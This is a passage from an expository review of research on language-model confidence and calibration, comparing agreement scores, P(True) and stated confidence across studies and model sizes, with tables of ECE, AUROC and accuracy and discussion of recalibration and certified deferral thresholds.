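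Stated confidence and P(True) both declined from the beginning of an answer to the end, while agreement was lowest in the middle. The researchers think this is because answers tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous. These recur across samples, while the middle of a biography covers particular jobs and dates that vary. Some of the agreement score's discrimination may therefore come from separating vague claims from specific ones, which is less useful to someone who wants to know which of two dates is wrong.

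### An error measure that averages over each answer

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, compared five older models: Llama 2 at 7B and 13B, Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama) at the same two sizes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each claim, they collected an agreement score, P(True) and a stated confidence. The questions came from LongFact and from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with more than one valid answer. They checked the claims with SAFE.

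Their main statistic is called fact-level ECE, but it doesn't compare each claim's score with that claim's verdict. For each answer, the calculation takes two averages:

average score = sum of the claims' scores ÷ number of claims

average correctness = sum of (correctness × relevance) ÷ number of claims

It then groups answers with similar average scores and measures the gap between the two averages in each group, as ordinary ECE does.

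Mistakes within an answer can cancel out when its claims are averaged. If an answer has one true, fully relevant claim with a score of 0 and one relevant false claim with a score of 1, both scores are as wrong as possible. But the answer's average score and average accuracy are both 0.5, so it adds nothing to the error. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, averaging lowered the ECE of the agreement score on Llama 3 8B's biographies from 0.100 for single claims to 0.056 for whole answers.

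The other consequence comes from the relevance weight, which counts a true statement as partly or wholly incorrect if it doesn't help to answer the question. A high score for such a statement then counts as overconfidence. A model that adds accurate background will therefore look worse calibrated than one that keeps to the point, even if both judge truth equally well.

| Model | ASQA: mean agreement score | ASQA: fact-level ECE | LongFact: mean agreement score | LongFact: fact-level ECE |
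|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.07 |

The mean agreement score stays close to 0.9 for all five models, while the calibration error (ECE) falls by half or more between the weakest and the strongest. Most of that drop probably comes from better answers rather than better scoring. The mean score can't exceed the mean correctness by more than the ECE, so the table gives a minimum for mean correctness. On ASQA, this minimum is 55% for Llama 2 7B and 73% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yuan and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results don't show whether the stronger models ranked claims any better.

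P(True) went against the trend on ASQA, where the error was 0.37 for Llama 2 13B and 0.30 for the 7B model. The larger model gave claims an average score of 0.97, close to answering "True" every time, while the smaller one averaged 0.66. On LongFact the order reversed, with errors of 0.16 for the 13B model and 0.35 for the 7B model. The error from answering "True" almost every time grows with the share of claims that are false.

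### ConFix, a rewriting method

Yuan and colleagues also used the scores to correct answers. Their method, ConFix, uses the average claim score in an answer as a threshold. Claims at or above the threshold serve as references. For each claim below it, the model lists the parts that might be wrong, such as a date or a name, and rewrites only those parts using the references. It can also reply that there is no error. The model then scores the new version, and ConFix keeps it if the score has gone up. Otherwise, ConFix tries again, up to a set limit.

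GPT-4 compared the revised claims with the originals. It judged 53% of Llama 2 13B's 418 revisions better and 27% worse. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's 108 revisions, the figures were 46% and 30%. Of Llama 2 7B's 207 revisions, GPT-4 judged 7% better and 81% worse. Vicuna 7B revised only two claims. All five models missed most of their errors. Llama 2 13B caught the most, at 31%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 14%.

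Yuan and colleagues blame the 7B model's poor calibration for its bad revisions. Its calibration error was larger than the 13B model's on LongFact, but on ASQA the two models' errors were almost equal for both agreement and stated confidence. The 7B model may instead be bad at writing corrections. The acceptance rule would not solve this problem, because it accepts a wrong revision whenever the model scores it above the original.

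Discarding doubtful claims seems safer than rewriting them. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, GPT-4o wrote new biographies using only the high-scoring claims from five samples. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.1% for Llama 3 8B, from 40.3% to 44.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 50.2% to 57.5% for Qwen2 7B.

### Results from newer models

Bouchard and colleagues tested five more recent models on biographies and on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded the objective ones against Wikipedia. To check the samples, they used a version of DeBERTa, a small language model trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, instead of having each model check its own. DeBERTa gives a probability, while other checkers give a yes or no. The agreement score is DeBERTa's average probability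 over ten samples.

| Model | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: agreement AUROC | Biographies: stated confidence AUROC | Science and geography: accuracy | Science and geography: agreement AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.3% | 0.794 | 0.65 | 70.7% | 0.671 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 0.755 | 0.59 | 68.5% | 0.669 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 0.774 | 0.66 | 68.0% | 0.718 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% | 0.724 | 0.61 | 74.1% | 0.703 |
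| Llama 4 Maverick | 68.6% | 0.791 | 0.69 | 73.4% | 0.672 |

Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of these models, so general capability is used here as a proxy for size. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than Flash, and GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o mini. In both pairs, the more capable model had the lower agreement AUROC on both sets of questions, although the two Gemini models were nearly tied on science and geography.

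On biographies, Gemini Pro's AUROC was 0.04 lower than Flash's. Accuracy doesn't explain this gap, because Pro was only one point more accurate and errors in the fact-check should therefore affect both models about equally. The choice of grader is also an unlikely cause. GPT-4o regraded samples of claims from four of the models and agreed with the original grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 89% to 92% of them, with no sign that Flash had graded its own claims more leniently.

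A more promising explanation is that samples from the more capable models resemble each other more. Bouchard and colleagues counted the distinct claims across all the samples for a question and divided by the number of claims in one answer. For biographies, the ratio was 3.03 for Flash and 2.62 for Pro, and 3.21 for GPT-4o mini and 2.72 for GPT-4o. When samples vary less, both false and true claims may recur more often. However, Bouchard and colleagues do not think Pro's low diversity harmed its scores much, and Llama 4 had one of the best AUROCs despite a fairly low ratio of 2.79.

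Stated confidence did not improve with capability here, unlike in the earlier study of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2. Its AUROC was lower for Pro than for Flash and lower for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini, on both sets of questions. Its ECE on biographies improved from 0.17 for GPT-4o mini to 0.09 for GPT-4o but worsened slightly from Flash to Pro. The models also picked one of six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", rather than a number out of ten as in the earlier study. The earlier gains may be specific to those model families or to asking for a number.

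Agreement scores can still be useful for strong models. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Scores based on five samples worked nearly as well as scores based on ten.

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) tested GPT-4o and five open models with 24B to 72B parameters on biographies of 50 people and on 50 LongFact topics. With plain agreement scores on the biographies, AUROC was 0.90 for Qwen2 72B, 0.88 for Mistral Small 24B, 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.82 for both Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and 0.73 for GPT-4o. This is a weak test of the effect of size because the models come from different families, but the smallest open model scored higher than both 70B models.

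Fan and colleagues wanted to catch errors that several samples share. A model that starts a biography with the wrong profession will often invent a career to match. Llama 3.3 70B, asked about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, described him as an Irish architect in three of five samples. One biography credited him with a firm, a landmark tower and two awards, and all eleven of its claims were false. The claim that he was an architect still had an agreement score of 0.60. (Fan and colleagues include the answer that the claim came from, so no claim can score below 0.20.)

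The IUQ method turns each claim into up to three short questions, which the same model answers in a separate session. Asked for Byrne's profession three times, Llama 3.3 answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. IUQ lowers its confidence in a claim when such answers contradict the claim or the text before it, and applies part of that penalty to later claims, with the effect shrinking as the answer goes on. On biographies, this raised AUROC by 0.016 for GPT-4o and by 0.028 to 0.047 for the other models. IUQ used about 47% more tokens than an earlier method that also compares samples.

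GPT-4o gained least, and it also contradicted itself least. On a scale where 1 means no contradictions, it averaged 0.93 on biographies, compared with 0.82 for Llama 3.3 and 0.68 for Mistral Small. Its errors were the hardest to detect, possibly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are mostly ones it repeats. Refusals may also have contributed. Fan and colleagues excluded answers in which a model declined to write about someone, which left 235 of a possible 250 GPT-4o biographies. The missing ones were probably about obscure people. If a model had guessed about them, its answers would have varied and its errors would have been easy to detect.

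### Fixed checkers and self-checking models

These results seem to conflict with the stronger link that Wang and colleagues found at 70B. No study has repeated another's design with only one part changed, so any explanation has to be inferred by comparing experiments that differ in several ways.

The most plausible explanation is the difference in which model checked the claims. Each Llama 2 model checked its own claims, while in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, Llama 3 8B checked both its own claims and those of the much stronger Llama 3 70B. If larger models do better because they are better at checking claims, this design would remove their advantage. The rise in stated confidence fits this explanation, because there the larger writers also had larger judges.

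The wording of the question may have added to the effect. The prompt for Llama 3 8B told the model not to use its own knowledge. The prompt from Wang and colleagues did not include this instruction, so a model could answer "true" because it already believed the statement, which may be what happened with the Russian Blue's charcoal coat. The agreement score would then partly reflect the model's direct judgement of the claim, much as P(True) does. A 70B model knows more than a 7B one, so this would improve its scores more.

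A much stronger checker seems to have made little difference for GPT-4o, which is some evidence that a better checker doesn't always help. GPT-4o's agreement AUROC on biographies was 0.724 with DeBERTa as the checker and 0.732 in the experiment by Fan and colleagues, where the checker was a large language model, apparently GPT-4o itself. However, the two studies covered different people and used different numbers of samples.

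Both findings would make sense if a model needs only a certain level of skill at checking, beyond which more skill adds little. Deciding whether a short text supports a sentence is easy for recent models. Llama 2 7B may have fallen short of that level, while Llama 3 8B reached it. Llama 2 7B's mean agreement score of 0.87 on ASQA, with an error of 0.32, is what we would expect from a checker that labels claims true too readily. On biographies by Llama 3 8B, fewer than half of the claims were true and the ECE was 0.10, so the mean score can't have been much above 0.57. The questions were different, though, and repetitive answers could also have produced the high scores on ASQA.

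The choice of statistic could matter as well. Wang and colleagues used correlation, which depends on how far apart the scores are, while AUROC depends only on their order. Fan and colleagues calculated both for IUQ's claim scores. On biographies, both statistics put the six models in the same order, from Qwen2 (correlation 0.74) down to GPT-4o (0.38). On LongFact the orders were similar, but Llama 3.3 was fifth by AUROC and third by correlation. Switching statistics is unlikely to reverse a large difference between models but might reverse a small one, and Wang and colleagues don't say how large a difference they found.

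Bouchard and colleagues also report correlations between an answer's average agreement score and its accuracy. On biographies, the correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.68 for GPT-4o mini and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The more capable model in each pair also had the lower correlation on science and geography. If the statistic alone explained the conflict, we would expect these correlations to rise with capability.

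Differences in accuracy probably explain the least. The two Llama 2 models were too close in accuracy for the difference to matter much. On LongFact, where most claims are true, errors in the fact-check could hide a real improvement. On the Llama 3 biographies, the agreement score was no better at 70B, and fact-check errors could not easily hide an improvement there unless the 70B model was far more accurate than the 8B one. That result came from the 8B checker, and the study has no figure for Llama 3 70B checking its own biographies.

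## Experiments that ask a model whether a statement is true

A researcher can ask a model directly whether a claim is true instead of comparing samples. The answer then depends mostly on what the model has learned. Larger models have usually learned more, so they should be better judges. But when models judge their own answers, a larger model also makes different mistakes from a smaller one, and these may be harder to spot.

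### Four model sizes in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested P(True) on Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. These were mainly base models, which continue a text and have had no chat training. Few people use base models directly, and the results are more than four years old.

The prompt labels the two options (A) True and (B) False and ends just before the answer letter, so P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" coming next. Kadavath and colleagues began with answers written by people. They took the correct option and a random wrong one from each multiple-choice question in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and asked the model about each option separately. The 52B model was well calibrated, except that it was overconfident when P(True) was close to 0 or 1.

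They then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing word. This is harder than judging random wrong options, which may be absurd, because the model already assigned a fairly high probability to any wrong answer it wrote.

Calibration on these answers was poor when the prompt contained only a fixed set of six handwritten examples, a condition the paper calls zero-shot. Typical scores lay near 0.5, and on arithmetic almost every answer scored above 0.5. Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt included 20 examples from the same test. The extra examples improved AUROC much less. They probably show the model how often answers to this kind of question are right, which moves the scores up or down without changing their order much. Someone checking one sentence in a biography seldom has 20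 similar sentences already labeled true or false.

Showing the model more of its own answers also helped. The model samples five answers at temperature 1.0, and the prompt lists all five before asking about one of them. In the paper's example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. The list shows the alternatives and which answer recurs, so P(True) contains some of the information in an agreement score. This improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with programs and maths solutions.

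Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. Kadavath and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers with P(True) above 0.5 with the accuracy of all answers, and the gap grew as the models got larger. Brier scores were a less useful guide because the small models, which got nearly every programming task wrong, could score very well by calling every answer false.

In a further test, models of four sizes judged one another's answers. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Answers from the largest model, 52B, were therefore the hardest to judge, but it still judged its own answers better than the smaller models judged theirs.

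### What rescaling the probabilities can fix

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at versions of their models that had been through chat training. These models' probabilities looked badly calibrated. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards the responses that earn the most reward and so makes its probabilities too extreme. Rescaling with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests.

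This is the same temperature that controls random sampling, applied here to the probabilities of the answer options. For a choice between true and false, it works on the odds, P(True) ÷ (1 − P(True)):

rescaled odds = original odds to the power of 1/T

With T = 2.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86, 0.9 becomes 0.71 and 0.01 becomes 0.14, while 0.5 does not change. The new score of 0.86 is right if 86% of the claims that the model originally scored 0.99 are true.

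Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, so a false claim that outscored a true one will still do so, and the AUROC of P(True) cannot improve. Rescaling also cannot move a score across 0.5. If a model gives every claim 0.99 but only 40% of the claims are true, even a very high temperature would only bring the scores close to 0.5, still about ten percentage points too high. Choosing the temperature also requires a set of claims already labeled true or false.

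The experiment with the chat-trained models used existing test questions and did not have the models judge their own answers. It therefore doesn't show that a temperature of 2.5, or any other, would calibrate P(True) for claims in a chat model's biographies. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that rescaling can't correct.

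### Models judging claims from their own biographies

Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, moved the true-or-false question from short answers to the claims in long ones. They split biographies into claims, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and asked the model that wrote each biography for its own verdicts. They report two rates:

- Self-Known is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct.
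- Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that the model judges incorrect.

A perfect judge would score 100% on both. The shortfall in Self-Unknown is the rate of false acceptance.

Tu and colleagues first compared three prompts on the 183 ChatGPT biographies for which Min and colleagues had collected human verdicts. One prompt showed the claim and asked if it was true. Another presented the claim as a question with a proposed answer, so "Lanny Flaherty is an American" became a question about his nationality with the answer "American". These two prompts gave similar results. The third added "None of the above" to the options "True" and "False". ChatGPT then stopped accepting many of the supported claims, but it still accepted almost all of the unsupported claims it had accepted before.

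The researchers take this to mean that ChatGPT was unsure of the claims it dropped, and they used the third option for all the other models. But adding the option lowered Self-Known and barely raised Self-Unknown, so the verdicts distinguished true claims from false ones less well. "None of the above" is also an odd option after "True" and "False", so some verdicts may have changed because the format confused ChatGPT.

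With this prompt, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus endorsed only about half of the supported claims in the biographies they had written (a Self-Known rate of around 50%). Tu and colleagues chart the rates for unsupported claims but describe them in the text only as "well above zero".

A plain yes-or-no question can produce the opposite problem, in which the model accepts wrong answers. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles and then judged its solutions. It accepted all of its correct answers but rejected only 4.34% of the wrong ones. This test used riddles instead of biographies, and a newer model, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the question's wording. Still, neither rate is informative alone, because a model that accepts everything has a perfect Self-Known rate.

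Tu and colleagues also propose a formula that links the two rates to factual accuracy. With K for Self-Known and U for Self-Unknown, it reads:

factual accuracy = (1 − U) ÷ (2 − U − K)

The derivation uses probabilities, but counting gives the same result. Let f be the share of claims that are true. Of all claims, the model correctly accepts a share f × K and wrongly accepts a share (1 − f) × (1 − U). If we assume that these shares add up to f, solving for f gives the formula. This assumption means that the model wrongly accepts exactly as many claims as it wrongly rejects.

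For ChatGPT, the formula's estimates came close to the accuracy that human annotators found, so the two kinds of mistake must have roughly cancelled out. They didn't cancel out for Gemini 2.5 Pro's riddles, where K is 1 and U is 0.0434, and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% instead of 39%. For a perfect judge, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Whatever the real accuracy is, it gives an estimate of 50% both for a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim and for one that guesses at random. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fails for an overconfident model.

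The formula also implies that accuracy falls as Self-Unknown rises, and the researchers saw this pattern in their data. This is more likely because the less accurate text contained cruder errors, which were easier to reject, than because recognising errors makes a model less accurate. Kadavath and colleagues also found that errors were easier to reject when small models wrote the answers.

In another experiment by Tu and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote more accurate biographies when the prompt included passages from Wikipedia, but it endorsed a smaller share of its supported claims. They suggest that the model had no prior knowledge of what the passages said. If so, a true claim can get a low score because the model never learned the fact.

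The study provides little evidence about the effect of model size. It covers models from several companies, most of unpublished size, and it leaves out biographies that a model declined to write. This exclusion removed 42% of the biographies for Claude 3 Opus and 0.4% for Mixtral 8x7B, so the models judged claims about different sets of people.

### A gain with size and an exception

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) offers a cleaner size comparison because its five small models include two Qwen2.5 chat models, with 1.5B and 7B parameters. Phalod tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. For each question, a program computed the probability the model assigned to each option's wording, averaged over its tokens, and picked the highest-scoring option instead of having the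 model write an answer. The same model then gave that option a P(True) score.

| Model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: AUROC | ARC: ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 27.9% | 0.525 | 0.538 | 26.5% | 0.363 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 49.2% | 0.765 | 0.272 | 43.9% | 0.548 | 0.307 |
| Phi-2 | 53.4% | 0.759 | 0.064 | 46.8% | 0.608 | 0.073 |
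| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 0.886 | 0.239 | 52.9% | 0.667 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 27.8% | 0.463 | 0.339 | 40.1% | 0.494 | 0.340 |

P(True) had an AUROC about 0.12 higher for Qwen 7B than for Qwen 1.5B on both tests. On ARC, the gain is too large to be due to chance. Phalod compared P(True) with a simpler score, the average wording probability, which had almost the same AUROC for both models. P(True) improved on it by 0.16 to 0.25 (95% interval) for the 1.5B model and by 0.29 to 0.37 for the 7B model. The ranking was also good enough to be useful, since the 7B model's error rate fell from 40% to 12% if it answered only the half of the ARC questions where P(True) was highest.

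On TruthfulQA, the gain depends on the prompt. Changing the opening sentence to present the task as an audit raised the 1.5B model's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 but barely changed the 7B model's, which reduced the difference between the sizes to less than 0.05. A simpler score, based on the total probability of an option's wording, needs no second question and reached 0.742 for the 7B model on this test.

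The models that ranked answers better were not always better calibrated. On TruthfulQA, the 7B model ranked its answers better than the 1.5B model but had a higher ECE. Phi-2 was far better calibrated than either Qwen model on both tests. Phalod also rescaled the option probabilities with a temperature. This can slightly change the order of the scores when there are more than two options, but it never changed AUROC by more than 0.025.

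The distilled 8B model is the largest of the five, yet its scores were no better than guessing. It is a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned using a much larger reasoning model. Parameter count alone doesn't predict how well a model judges its answers. But this model also got only 27.8% of the ARC questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It was trained to reason at length before answering and had no opportunity to do so, either when choosing answers or when judging them, so the result may reflect this way of asking more than what the model knows.

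In this experiment, a model's accuracy is a better guide to its AUROC than its size is. On TruthfulQA, the five models rank in the same order by accuracy as by AUROC, and on ARC the two orders are nearly the same. The distilled model fits this pattern because it performed like a much weaker model at both steps.

### Newer chat models writing their own answers

Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler did not find the link between accuracy and AUROC in their September 2026 study, *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*. They had five chat models write short answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU (many academic subjects) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The most capable model was GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not published.

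| Model | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: AUROC | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy | MedMCQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 36.5% | 0.572 | 34.9% | 0.669 | 20.2% | 0.652 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 0.712 | 38.5% | 0.668 | 19.1% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.7% | 0.731 | 48.1% | 0.663 | 30.9% | 0.675 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.0% | 0.509 | 60.0% | 0.506 | 40.1% | 0.500 |
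| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.708 | 55.8% | 0.622 | 42.2% | 0.639 |

On MMLU and MedMCQA, the 3B model ranked its answers slightly better than GPT-4.1 did, although GPT-4.1 answered far more questions correctly. GPT-OSS 120B was at chance on all three tests. It is another reasoning model, so the probability it assigns to a single letter without reasoning first may be a poor measure of its judgement. Averaging the token probabilities of its answers gave a much better AUROC, between 0.65 and 0.74.

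These models come from four companies, so differences in training could hide an effect of size. The models also had to judge whether each answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model might reject a correct answer for being uninformative. The prompts apparently left out the answer options for the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MedMCQA. Some of these questions would make little sense without the options, and the grader could then mark down a reasonable answer.

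A plausible reason why AUROC rose with ability in Phalod's experiment but not in Kapikiran and colleagues' is that the answers came from different sources. Phalod's models chose among options that people had written, so a more capable model did not create subtler errors for itself. The models that Kapikiran and colleagues tested wrote their own answers, so their errors changed along with their ability to judge.

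### Separating the writer from the judge

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, had five chat models judge their own and each other's answers with P(True), giving 25 combinations from which the effects of writer and judge can be measured separately. AUROC depended much more on the judge than on the writer. Averaged over the five writers, it ranged from 0.55 with Mistral 7B as the judge to 0.82 with Qwen3 8B. Averaged over the five judges, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.74 depending on the writer.

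Mistral 7B was the worst judge, and its answers were the easiest for all five models to judge. Qwen3 8B was the best judge of every model's answers, although it is almost the same size as Mistral 7B. The gap between these two models was wider than the gap between the two Qwen2.5 models in Phalod's tests.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model has inside knowledge of its own answers and found no consistent advantage. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B did worst on their own answers, while Mistral 7B did best on its own. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found a small advantage in a related test, in which they trained two 12B models to predict which trivia questions each could answer. Each model gave an average probability of about 0.47 to questions that only it got right and 0.41 to questions that only the other got right. If such knowledge exists, it seems to matter less than how much the judge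 knows about the subject, and models' tendency to favour their own answers could cancel it out.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of size within one model family, Google's Gemma 3. In this experiment they fine-tuned each judge on examples of the writer's right and wrong answers, so the results don't apply directly to a model that is only prompted. The table shows the share of verdicts that were correct.

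| Writer | Judged by Gemma 3 4B | Judged by Gemma 3 12B | Judged by Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.2% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.4% | 81.2% | 82.5% |

Accuracy rises from left to right in every row, so larger judges did better regardless of which model wrote the answers. A study in which each model judges only its own answers would include just the diagonal, where accuracy rises from 68.7% to 82.5%. Part of that rise comes from larger models giving better answers. Gemma 3 27B answers 78.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that called all its answers correct would be right 78.8% of the time. The 27B model's verdicts on its own answers beat this by less than four points. Only AUROC or separate rates for right and wrong answers could remove the effect of better answers.

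*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often 15 chat models accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones. Fourteen of the models had 2B to 72B parameters. The models judged each other's answers to problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. When the models that wrote the answers were more capable, the judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. This matches the pattern from 2022, but in chat models and with a different way of judging.

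More capable models were generally better judges, but how much better depended on the difficulty of the problem. On easy problems, extra ability soon stopped helping. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with ability, and on the hardest problems it improved only once the model was capable enough. A comparison of two model sizes could therefore show a large gain, a small one or none, depending on which questions the researchers chose.

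When each model judges only its own answers, an AUROC that stays flat as models get larger can mean that size has no effect, or that larger models judge better but make errors that are harder to detect, and the two effects cancel out. A rising AUROC is easier to interpret. If the questions and grading stayed the same, judging must have improved by more than enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of detecting errors. If this also holds for the Llama 2 biographies, where each model checked its own claims, the 70B model's advantage as a checker may be larger than the difference between the two correlations suggests.

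## Surveys of the confidence models state in words or numbers

Stated confidence is the easiest endorsement score to collect because it requires only one answer and no access to token probabilities. Researchers can therefore put the same question to many models. In most surveys from 2026, larger or more accurate models have lower calibration error. Much of that improvement comes from the models getting more answers right while the confidence they state barely changes.

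### A nearly constant confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA with a letter and a whole-number confidence out of 100, making 25,168 predictions in total. The version of TruthfulQA that Shen started from listed the correct option first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing.

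The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Accuracy varied far more, as the Qwen2.5 family shows.

| Qwen2.5 model | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
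| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

On ARC, ECE fell from 0.497 for the 0.5B model to 0.023 for the 14B model, mostly because accuracy rose, so the fall is not strong evidence of better self-knowledge. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the 14B model's average confidence must have been between 0.89 and 0.95. The 0.5B model's average was about 0.83, assuming it was overconfident throughout. Confidence therefore rose by roughly 0.1 while accuracy rose by 0.58. Between 1.5B and 3B, accuracy improved by 8.5 points but ECE got slightly worse, because the 3B model was also more confident.

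AUROC rises with size in this family, but only from chance level to weak discrimination. On ARC, the Llama models' AUROC barely rose, from 0.531 at 1B to 0.533 at 3B and 0.538 at 8B, although accuracy went from 26.4% to 75.8%. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence gave practically no help in finding its errors, of which there were about 137.

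Shen also reworded the prompt for three models on TruthfulQA. Median confidence stayed at 0.90 to 0.95, so the overconfidence does not depend on one wording. The ranking results may depend more on the wording. Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC 0.14 higher than Gemma 3 1B with the original prompt, but all three models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58 with the new prompt.

### Recalibration and certified thresholds

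If a model is right 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, recalibration converts its 90% to 60%, using a function fitted on questions with known answers. Temperature scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, and Shen proves that the same is true of every strictly increasing function. For example, if such a function converts 90% to 60%, a user who accepted answers at 90% or above before recalibration would accept the same answers at 60% or above afterward.

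Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, so if a model's confidence is always above 0.5 and its accuracy is below 0.5, its ECE will stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. This limit applied to eight of the 22 model-test pairs. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA, the limit was 0.276 and the ECE at the best temperature was 0.283.

Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a constant:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

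The log-odds of a score c are ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), and the constant b in Platt scaling can push every score below 0.5. On ARC, Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.687 with its raw scores, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. Its accuracy was still only 25.5%, and its AUROC was 0.516. The Platt-scaled scores must therefore mostly be close to the model's overall accuracy, which makes them useful as a warning about the model, but they give little information about any one answer.

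Shen then asked whether these models could safely answer alone above some confidence threshold, with the remaining questions passed to a person. For each candidate threshold, the test counts the errors among the accepted answers in a set of 200 labelled questions and uses a standard statistical formula (the Clopper-Pearson bound) to calculate the highest plausible true error rate. The threshold is certified if this rate is within the user's limit. The procedure allows a 5% chance of being wrong, divided among all the thresholds it tries.

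With 20 candidate thresholds, the allowed chance of wrongly certifying each one is 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. If the accepted answers contain no errors, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.0025, where n is the number of accepted answers, so at least 57 are needed. A limit of 20% requires at least 27. Any errors raise these numbers.

At a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 pairings earned a certificate, and at 10% none did.

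| Certified at a 20% limit | Share of test questions answered | Error rate on those answers | Error rate on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

The last column shows that the confidence scores contributed little on ARC, where the 14B model was accurate enough to qualify while answering nearly every question. Its confidence scores helped substantially only on TruthfulQA, where using them cut the error rate by a third but left more than half of the questions to a person.

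A model can be safe at a given limit and still not get a certificate. Gemma 3 12B got none on ARC, although its overall error rate was 10.8%, and the reason may be an unlucky set of 200 questions. The sample size is also much of the reason no model got a certificate at the 10% limit. A model with Qwen2.5 14B's error rate would make about 16 mistakes in 200 questions, and with that many mistakes a true error rate of 12% would still be plausible, even for a single threshold chosen in advance.

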